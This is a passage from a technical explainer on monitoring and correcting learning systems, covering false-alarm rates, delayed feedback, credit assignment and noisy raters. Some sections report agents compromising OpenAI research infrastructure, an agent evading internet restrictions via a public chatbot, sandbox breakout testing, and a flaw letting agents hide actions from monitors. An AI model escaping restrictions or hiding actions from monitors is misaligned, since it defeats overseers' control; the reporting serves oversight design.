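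After five correction episodes, PHIL's average success rate was 70.3% with one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, which has no preview. With a large pretrained policy, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. These gaps reflect both the earlier warning and the different training method. Early corrections also led to about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as late ones, which is better evidence for the effect of timing itself. A robot trained mostly on examples of people recovering from errors may copy the recovery even when nothing has gone wrong.

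### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one step in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 99% of bad steps but misfires on 1% of good ones. In a million steps:

- 100 steps are bad, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 steps are good, and the monitor misfires on 9,999 of them.
- Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about one in a hundred.

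If each alarm takes a minute to check, the team needs 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to find 99 bad steps. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may dismiss the next one out of habit. The table shows how much these figures depend on the misfire rate.

| Misfires on good steps | Alarms per million steps | Share that are real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,098 | 1% | 168 hours |
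| 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.01% | 199 | 50% | 3.3 hours |

Improving the catch rate would barely change these figures, because a monitor that caught every bad step would find only one more. It helps far more to have a second monitor with the same accuracy check the 10,098 alarms, which leaves about 198, half of them real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, because a second monitor that misfires on the same steps as the first would remove few false alarms.

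The share of alarms that are real also falls as the learner improves, even if the monitor stays just as accurate. If only one step in 100,000 is bad, as with the careful Pong learner, only about one in a thousand of the original monitor's alarms is real. A team that keeps the same threshold will then spend almost all its time on false alarms.

Whether a threshold is too low depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking one move in Pong has little effect, so false alarms hardly matter as long as the learner can still learn. But pausing a training run that rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each wastes $20,000 an hour. If about one alarm in 100 is real, pausing for an hour after every alarm would cost about $2 million for each real problem caught. A low threshold makes sense for responses that disrupt little, such as blocking an action or running a second automatic check, and a higher one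 for calling a person or stopping the run.

A threshold change should be judged by the alarms it adds. Suppose a lower threshold raises the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% and the misfire rate from 1% to 5%. In a million steps, the monitor catches about one more bad step and produces 40,000 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the harm would be disastrous and the response is automatic, but no team could check all those alarms by hand.

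### Pausing a whole training run

In 2026, OpenAI adopted a time limit for resolving serious alarms. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes monitoring in several stages. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more. The investigators look at the model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals, so relying on it alone would be risky.

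OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, about an hour passes before the pause.

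Under this rule, staff pause training when in doubt. Pausing is easier to justify after half an hour of investigation than at the first alarm, because the investigation should have ruled out many false alarms. In the earlier example, if staff could rule out 99% of the false alarms in that time, about half of the remaining alarms would be real.

Even when nothing goes wrong, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate their outputs. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as its model Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a newer model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed that classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

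The company stopped work on a larger scale three times that year:

| When work stopped | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The container service used for training | The discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure | Some workloads resumed later under tighter controls |
| Summer, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face and signs of Astra's cyber capabilities | After two weeks |
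| From 20 September | One training run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions | 1 October, except for the affected model |

The July date comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI wrote in August that the stronger security had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Some research continued during the two-week pause, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause.

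In September, the monitoring worked but the response was slow. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's incident report. An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access had sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rule allows for the most serious alerts. Teams that rely on such a rule should therefore rehearse stopping a run and name one person who can order a stop without further discussion.

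OpenAI could justify the wider pause without estimating the probability of harm, because its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and this turned out to be false. Other developers could use the same kind of trigger by writing down in advance what the safety of a run depends on and pausing when any of it fails. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the affected model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised what the agent did.

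A Reuters brief by Jaspreet Singh dates the incident to 2 September, but the incident report quoted by Business Standard gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company stopped the affected run before deciding on the wider pause, so other work may have stopped for slightly less than 11 days.

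Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and the company said it had fixed them. Outsiders have not confirmed that all its defences now work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

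## Handling delay between behaviour and correction

Supervisors rarely correct a learner at the moment it goes wrong. A person needs a fraction of a second to press a key, and a company may need months to trace a fault in a chatbot. Because the learner has done other things by the time the correction arrives, the training algorithm may attribute the correction to the wrong action. The learner may also have changed in the meantime, so that a correction that was once right is now too strong or unnecessary.

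### Matching a press to an action

In TAMER's Mountain Car task, the car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a supervisor had seen an action and pressed a key, the car had usually taken several more. TAMER's designers, Knox and Stone, treated the supervisor's reaction time as a probability distribution. They assumed that each press refers to a single recent step. Since the algorithm can't know which one, it divides the credit:

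**credit for a step = probability that the delay falls between the end of that step and its start**

For Mountain Car, they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. This range is 400 milliseconds wide, so every 100 milliseconds of it carries a probability of 0.25. Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends:

| Step | Time before the press | Overlap with the 200–600 ms range | Credit |
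|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0–150 ms | None | 0 |
| One earlier | 150–300 ms | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 300–450 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 450–600 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |

The newest step gets no credit because nobody could have reacted to it yet. If the press arrives halfway through a step instead, the credits are 0, 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875.

TAMER then trains on a mix of the steps, weighted by their credit. Suppose its model tracks only which way the car pushes, and the car pushed right for two steps and then left for two. Pressing "good" might assign 0.75 of the credit to pushing right and 0.25 to pushing left. If the model predicted 0 and the step size is 0.1, the weight for pushing right rises by 0.075 and the weight for pushing left by 0.025. An algorithm that credited only the newest step would have reinforced only pushing left.

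A single press can still credit the wrong action, but the errors tend to even out over many presses. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) describes a later version of TAMER in which every time step produces one training example that combines all the presses that credit it. A step with credits of 0.375 and 0.25 from two presses of "good" would get a label of 0.625.

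The right distribution depends on the task. Knox and Stone took their minimum delay of 0.2 seconds from a study of visual search, which found that people respond more slowly when there are more items to search. A cluttered scene therefore probably needs a later window. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), researchers have hardly explored which distribution works best, and many use a uniform one.

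In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of delayed feedback, using a program as the supervisor. The learner had to find the goal in a small maze, and the program signalled approval of moves that brought it closer. In the delayed condition, 30% of signals arrived at once, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. When the algorithm added the signals to the reward as if they were immediate, the learner did better than one without feedback if there was no delay, but only about as well if the signals were delayed.

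DQN-TAMER, which keeps a model of approval separate from its value estimate, performed well even though it wrongly treated all three delays as equally likely. This is encouraging for designers who don't know how fast their supervisors react, but it doesn't show that spreading the credit caused the good performance. An even three-way split gives the right step a third of each signal, only slightly more than the 30% of signals that arrived on time. Keeping approval separate from the task reward may have mattered more.

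### One reward for hundreds of thousands of tokens

Knowing people's reaction times doesn't help locate a mistake when the only signal is a reward at the end of a long task, because the mistake could be anywhere in the task. Zhang (2026) puts the length of a typical reasoning answer at 500 to 30,000 tokens in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models. An agent that browses the web or writes software may take 10 to 100 turns or more and often uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

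A common algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't try to identify which action caused an attempt to succeed or fail. It has the model attempt each task several times, then compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so in a simple version every token of the successful attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and every token of the failures gets −0.25. Zhang notes that a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. A bad call in a successful attempt is rewarded along with everything else.

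Cursor ran into this problem with its coding model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) gives the example of a model that tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The one bad call has almost no effect on the final reward, so training does little to discourage it.

Cursor's remedy is to aim written feedback at the faulty step:

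1. Find the turn where the model could have done better.
2. Insert a short hint into the text that the model sees at that point, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to choose each token with the hint in place. The hinted model acts as the teacher.
4. Train the model without the hint to match those probabilities, for that turn only.

The ordinary reward for the whole task stays in place. The hint is temporary, and the aim is for the model to behave as if it had received one.

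Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, had published a similar method in January. Their model attempts a task, receives feedback such as an error message, and then scores its own attempt again with the feedback in view. Each possible token gets its own signal:

**signal = ln(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)**

Suppose the model would choose a missing tool with a probability of 0.6 and a valid one with a probability of 0.3, and the feedback changes these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.9. The missing tool's signal is −3.4 and the valid tool's is +1.1. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get a signal of 0, so the correction applies mainly to the mistake.

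On a set of competitive programming problems, a model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. But in tests where the model could learn only from its own successful attempts, GRPO was ahead on biology questions after five hours of training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* shows that updates in earlier methods of this kind, including Hübotter and colleagues', can make a worse action more likely even when the teacher is better than the learner. The problem comes from how these methods measure the difference between the teacher's and the learner's probabilities. Measuring it in the opposite direction, from the teacher's to the learner's, avoids this. Cursor has not reported how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from the hints.

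Targeted feedback also requires a person or program to find the faulty step. This is easy when a tool returns an error but hard when an agent makes a poor design decision that causes trouble fifty turns later. Reading the log may not reveal which step was at fault. Suppose an agent restarts a program in half its attempts, leaves it running in the rest, and always succeeds. Perhaps restarting always works and leaving the program alone works only when a hidden fault is absent. The reverse could also be true and would produce the same log. Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to show that a text record can fail to reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. A better test is to restore the environment to its exact state before the action, try an alternative, and compare the results over several runs.

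### How delay limits the gain

Even when everyone knows which action was at fault, a late correction can do harm because the learner has moved on. The basic feedback loop shows how. With a delay of d rounds, it becomes:

**next error = present error − K × error observed d rounds ago**

The limit on the gain, K, is the value at which the error keeps swinging back and forth by the same amount. We can picture this error as the height of a point on the rim of a wheel with a radius of 1 that turns by the same angle, θ, every round.

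In one round, the point moves a straight-line distance of 2 sin(θ/2), at right angles to where its spoke is halfway through the round. The correction has to produce exactly this movement. The correction has a length of K and points directly away from where the spoke was d rounds ago. The lengths match if K = 2 sin(θ/2). The directions match if the wheel makes a quarter turn in the d + ½ rounds between the observation and the middle of the movement, which makes θ equal to 180° ÷ (2d + 1). With π standing for 180°, the limit is therefore:

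**K must stay below 2 sin(π ÷ (2(2d + 1)))**

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*PipeMare*, 2019) proved the same limit for a method of training neural networks across many chips, where each update uses slightly outdated calculations. The table gives the limit for several delays, and the largest gain at which a steady initial error shrinks without crossing zero.

| Delay in rounds (d) | Error settles if K is below | No overshoot if K is at most |
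|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

A gain of 0.5 is therefore safe with a delay of two rounds but not with three. With a three-round delay, the robot arm that brings a plug down 8 millimetres to the left of its slot misses by that distance four times before the first correction takes effect. The miss then falls to 4 millimetres and to 0. But the next two corrections are still based on the earlier 8-millimetre misses, so the arm lands 4 and then 8 millimetres to the right of the slot. The miss grows to 10 millimetres before the corrections start to reduce it.

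| Widest miss on each swing | Delay of two rounds | Delay of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 mm left | 8 mm left |
| First swing | 6 mm right | 10 mm right |
| Second swing | 4.5 mm left | 12 mm left |
| Third swing | 3.25 mm right | 14.25 mm right |
| Fourth swing | 2.25 mm left | 16.75 mm left |

The supervisor's judgement is the same across the columns, with each correction equal to half of a perfectly measured error. One extra round of delay makes the loop get steadily worse instead of settling.

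Yang and colleagues checked the formula in a simulated loop with random noise. At a delay of ten rounds, a gain of 0.2, above the limit of 0.15, led to runaway errors. They also fitted a model with 12 adjustable numbers to a real dataset, and training broke down at the gains the formula predicted.

### Why real training can behave differently

The simple law assumes a fixed target, a single error and corrections whose effect is proportional to their size. Reinforcement learning satisfies none of these assumptions. The learner generates its own training data, so a change in its policy also changes the data it learns from next.

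Developers of language models face delay even when no person is involved. To avoid leaving chips idle, many use one group of machines to generate answers while another trains the model. By the time an answer reaches the training machines, the model may have been updated several times. In experiments in *GAC* (2026), training was stable without this lag, but with lag settings of 8, 16 and 32 it collapsed at around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. The runs with settings of 16 and 32 never recovered.

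Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the lag, by refreshing the answer-generating copy of the model only once every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling the interval roughly halved it. This resembles the simple law, in which the limit on K is also roughly inversely proportional to the delay once the delay is long.

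In the simple loop, a gain above the limit produces visible swings almost from the start, but Song and colleagues' unstable models could improve for a long time before their reward suddenly dropped. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. If a run collapses after 200 updates, halving the rate may therefore only postpone the collapse to about update 400, and a developer who stops watching at update 300 would wrongly conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem.

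Their explanation is that outdated data can push the model further in the direction it has just moved, instead of back and forth across a target. The model then drifts until the old answers are no longer a useful guide. This depends on the drift keeping the same direction from one refresh to the next, which they assume in their analysis but do not prove for real systems.

Some delays do little damage. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that keeps answers within three versions of the current model. Fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one version old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. The older answers tended to be longer, so they were more likely to be unfinished when the model changed. This shows that slightly old answers can be as accurate as fresh ones, but it is weaker evidence about how well a model learns from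 them.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces much of the damage from very old data to updates that lower the probability of a token in an old answer when the current model has already become much less likely to choose it. The rest of the old data still contained useful information.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A case at OpenAI involved both kinds of delay, over months rather than milliseconds. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

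OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for those words to be included. The company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words were still not common enough to seem alarming, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

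Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated again and found that they were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

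The instructions explained some of this, but the rise from one model to the next suggested that training was amplifying the habit. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. Comparing answers to the same task mattered because a story about folklore might contain goblins for good reason. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

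OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the style had spread from one to the other. Reusing the model's outputs could then strengthen it:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model produces more answers with goblins.
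3. Developers use some of those answers as examples when they fine-tune a model.
4. The model learns the habit from the examples too, including in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that the model used raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

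OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added a stopgap instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless this was clearly relevant to the user's request (quoted in Willison, 2026).

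OpenAI's explanation of where the habit was rewarded is convincing, because OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks. Its account of how the habit spread is less certain. Mentions rose together in outputs with the Nerdy instructions and outputs without them, which is consistent with the habit spreading from one to the other, but a separate cause could also have raised both. OpenAI does not describe a training run with only that reward removed. The drop in GPT-5.4's mentions in March doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it came from retiring the personality, not from retraining the model.

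The delay mattered because the fault kept growing while nobody was correcting it. At the first sign, in November, the company had counted uses of two words but had no explanation. By the time it had one, the next model had already learned from the affected outputs, so the correction came one model too late.

### Shortening a delay

Slowing the task down is the simplest way to help a person who presses keys. Under Knox and Stone's assumption, if each Mountain Car step lasted 750 milliseconds instead of 150, a press at the end of a step would apply to that step alone. But slowing a simulation can change the nature of the task, and slowing isn't possible with a real helicopter.

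Developers can also retrain more often, as Cursor does with its five-hour cycle, but short cycles may become harder to maintain. Users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit, according to Jackson and colleagues, who expect agents to work alone for longer and get feedback every few hours or less often. Each reaction would then arrive later but carry more information, because the user would be judging a finished result.

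When one group of machines generates answers and another trains the model on them, it helps to measure where the lag comes from. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that happen while the model is still writing an answer from those that happen while the finished answer waits for training. Developers can shorten the wait by using answers sooner or generating fewer in advance. The lag from writing is harder to reduce because long answers take time. Limiting the total lag sped up learning in the paper's experiments.

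For slow faults such as the goblins, most of the delay comes from diagnosis. A team can shorten it by recording which reward signals contributed to each output's score, so that an audit can begin as soon as a strange habit appears. Even a harmless habit is worth investigating early if the model's outputs will become training data for the next model.

### Living with a delay

If a team can't shorten the delay, it can make the corrections smaller. Yang and colleagues considered dividing the step size by the delay, but warned that this can make the steps very small. Song and colleagues' results suggest testing the chosen setting for as long as the real training run will last.

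A supervisor who makes occasional large changes, such as adjusting a reward, does better to wait until each change has taken effect before making another. With a delay of three rounds, correcting half the observed error every round sent the robot arm further off target each time. If the supervisor makes the same correction only every fourth round, the miss falls from 8 millimetres to 4, then 2, then 1. This takes 12 rounds but never overshoots. A supervisor who can't wait should keep a record of corrections that have not yet taken effect and subtract their expected results from the observed error before deciding on another.

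Old data can remain useful if the algorithm gives it less weight. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot folding contest, reduces the share of each batch of recorded practice by 2% each training round, so a batch loses half its influence after about 34 rounds. Demonstrations and human corrections keep a fixed share, presumably because the right action in a situation doesn't change as the system learns. The system also saves its predictions of success when it collects the data and never recalculates them, because a model trained on an attempt becomes overconfident about how it ended. As those predictions age, the system relies more on what actually happened in each attempt.

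A temporary fix can limit the harm while a slower correction is under way. OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 took effect without retraining, but it only suppressed the model's habit of mentioning goblins. The habit could return when someone ran Codex without the instruction, and OpenAI published a command for doing so.

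## Working with noisy and inconsistent human signals

Even a correction that arrives on time can be wrong. Supervisors tend to call every such fault noise, but there are four different problems, and each needs its own remedy:

- **Random error:** Someone presses the wrong key or misses a detail. More ratings of the same behaviour help, because slips without a pattern tend to cancel out.
- **Disagreement between people:** Two careful raters want different things. More ratings measure the split more precisely but can't remove it, so the team has to decide which preference to train for, or whether to serve both.
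- **Drift:** One person's standards change over hours or weeks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.
- **Shared bias:** Most raters make the same mistake, such as preferring a longer, more fluent or more agreeable answer. The remedy is to change what they see or what they know, for example by checking facts or comparing answers of equal length.

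*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A team that mistakes disagreement for error and discards every minority answer may train the model to ignore what those groups want.

### How much repetition helps

Suppose a rater judges a clip of behaviour correctly 70% of the time. If five such raters judge it independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

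**10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84**

The 10 and the 5 count the ways in which exactly three or exactly four of the five can be right.

Now suppose the raters share a weakness. One clip in five is misleading, perhaps because the camera angle hides a failed grip. Each rater judges these clips correctly only 30% of the time, and the other clips 80% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy would still be 70%, the same as before.

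| Raters per clip | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Extra raters make the majority more reliably wrong about the misleading clips. A second camera would help more than a tenth rater.

Five ratings per clip also cost five times as much as one. A learner that trains on many similar clips already averages out some of the random error, so if raters are fairly reliable, it may be better to have them judge new clips than to have them rate the same clips again.

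### Weighing approvals by their reliability

When ratings arrive one at a time during training, the learner has to decide how far to trust each one. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each press as a claim that the action was right or wrong, and assume that the claim is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, then:

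**probability that the action is good = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)**

With C at 0.8 and a surplus of two approvals, this is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Each disapproval cancels one approval, so five approvals and three disapprovals count the same as two approvals alone.

Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by C ÷ (1 − C), where C is the probability that the supervisor's feedback is correct. This factor is 4 when C is 0.8 but only about 1.2 when C is 0.55. To establish with 94% probability that an action is good, the less reliable supervisor must give 14 more approvals than disapprovals. For a good action, that takes about 140 button presses on average, compared with three or four from the more reliable supervisor.

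The algorithm, called Advise, then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the learner has estimated from the task reward. Suppose the learner's own experience gives "left" a 0.7 chance of being the best action and "right" a 0.3 chance, and the supervisor has approved "right" once. If only one of the two can be best, the feedback alone gives "right" 0.8 and "left" 0.2. The products are 0.24 for "right" and 0.14 for "left", so the learner goes right with a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

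Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program giving the feedback. When the feedback was right only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well as a learner that got none. Three methods that turned the feedback into numerical rewards did worse in Pac-Man than they would have without it.

In those tests, Advise had the advantage of being given the true C. When the researchers gave it an estimate of 0.55 instead of the true 0.8, it gained almost nothing from the feedback. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these small games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. At C = 1, a single mistaken approval makes the learner certain that the wrong action is right. The formula also treats each press as independent evidence, so a supervisor who misunderstood the task and approved the same mistake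 ten times would badly mislead the learner.

### What silence means

When a dog trainer gives treats for good behaviour and otherwise does nothing, the lack of a treat suggests that the behaviour wasn't good. TAMER and Advise learn nothing from this kind of silence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes each trainer with three numbers: how often they misjudge an action, how often they stay silent after an action they consider right, and how often they stay silent after one they consider wrong.

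Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, and the learner starts out with no idea whether its action was right. If the trainer is silent after 10% of the actions that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong, the chances of silence are:

- **After a right action:** 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14
- **After a wrong action:** 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

Silence therefore means that the action was right with a probability of only 14%. The table compares this trainer with two others.

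| Strategy | Silent when the action seems right | Silent when it seems wrong | Chance that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Punishment-focused | 90% | 10% | 86% |

To see which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats. Of 227 training sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced and 6 punishment-focused, and in 3 the trainer was mostly silent. But some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. When paid online participants trained the same dog, 151 of 178 sessions were balanced. Designers therefore can't assume that silence means the same thing from every trainer.

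The I-SABL algorithm infers the trainer's strategy during training. In situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right, it checks whether silence tends to follow right or wrong actions, then uses the result to interpret silence in other situations. I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to learn the whole task than SABL, a version that ignored silence.

SABL, which does not interpret silence, reached fully correct behaviour in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that averaged the presses as rewards. Much of the benefit therefore came from treating a press as fallible evidence about which action is right.

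The volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong about 8.5% of the time, and one admitted to hitting the wrong buttons. People also changed strategy partway through about 15% of sessions in the first study, which the model doesn't allow for. Most often, they started to punish mistakes as well as reward successes.

### When the supervisor leaves

Silence can also mean that nobody is watching any more. Arakawa and colleagues included this in the simulated supervisor they used to test DQN-TAMER. Their model of human feedback has five features:

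1. It is binary, meaning that each signal is only good or bad.
2. It arrives late.
3. It is missing at random from some steps.
4. It stops altogether after a while.
5. It may consist of natural reactions, such as facial expressions, which software can misread.

DQN-TAMER scores each action by adding its predicted task reward to its predicted human approval. The weight on approval shrinks by 0.01% at every step, halving after about 6,900 steps, so the scores gradually come to depend mostly on task reward.

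In the maze and in a game about delivering taxi passengers, the simulated supervisor left after 30 attempts. A learner that relied on approval alone then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task reward. In the maze, less frequent feedback slowed every method and affected the approval-only learner most.

The simulated supervisor followed a fixed rule and never pressed the wrong button, so these runs tested missing and late feedback but not mistaken feedback. The researchers also trained a small robot car to get through a real maze, using a camera and software that read a person's face. A happy face counted as approval, and expressions such as anger or disgust counted as disapproval. The software confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time, yet the car learned the route. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it shows that such errors needn't prevent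 learning but not how much they slow it.

### Learning from corrections of mixed quality

Corrections can be unreliable too, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found when they scored takeovers for their Q-OIL study. One safeguard is to combine corrections with a rough task reward, in the hope that the two will be wrong in different situations.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called ICoPro in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*. The supervisor watches short recorded stretches of behaviour and can pick a moment in each and name a better action. Training raises the value estimate of that action until it exceeds the estimate for every alternative by a set margin. The learner then trains on the task reward while trying to preserve the margin. For situations without a correction, a recent copy of the learner supplies the preferred action,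 which keeps training stable.

In tests of ICoPro where a program acted as the supervisor, the program corrected at most 1% of the learner's steps. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the learner averaged 2 points with the reward alone, 25 with corrections alone and 62 with both, while the program scored 66. In *Seaquest*, the learner outscored the program, 1,275 to 1,072. ICoPro still performed well when the researchers replaced up to a quarter of the corrections with random actions.

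The main simulated supervisor corrected the moments where its advice would make the biggest difference. Real people are unlikely to pick those moments as precisely, but a small test with them was still encouraging. After 500 human corrections, ICoPro scored 7.83 in *Pong*, where scores range from −21 to 21, while a policy that only copied the corrections scored −11.26. In a driving simulation, ICoPro crashed in 22% of attempts and the copying policy in 41%.

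Corrections can be even worse on a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator with motion-capture equipment and a headset took over the robot's whole body when its policy was about to fail. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adjusted to its posture. HG-DAgger trains a policy to copy every correction, so its policy learned this hesitation and performed worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

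ROVE splits each rescued attempt into the robot's own behaviour, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It places the penalty for failure at the end of the adjustment, so hesitation during the adjustment counts as part of the failure instead of the recovery.

ROVE also uses a deliberately optimistic value estimate. Suppose half the recorded recoveries from a certain position take 100 steps and half take 300, and each step scores −1. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −200. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that are better than the estimate. With a weight of nine to one, the estimate would be −120, so slow recoveries would count as worse than expected. Training then marks each stretch of behaviour as good or bad, and the finished policy is meant to produce the good kind.

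Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. Each policy had 20 trials at the first task and 30 at the second. The evidence for placing the penalty late is weaker. In a version of ROVE that looked further ahead, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials out of 20, which could be chance. Optimism is also risky, because a recovery that succeeded by luck can make a bad position look safe.

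### How often raters of language models agree

If every comparison between two answers has a correct choice and each rater makes it independently with probability C, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

**chance of agreement = C² + (1 − C)²**

Raters who are each right 80% of the time agree only 68% of the time, so moderate agreement can still come from fairly reliable people.

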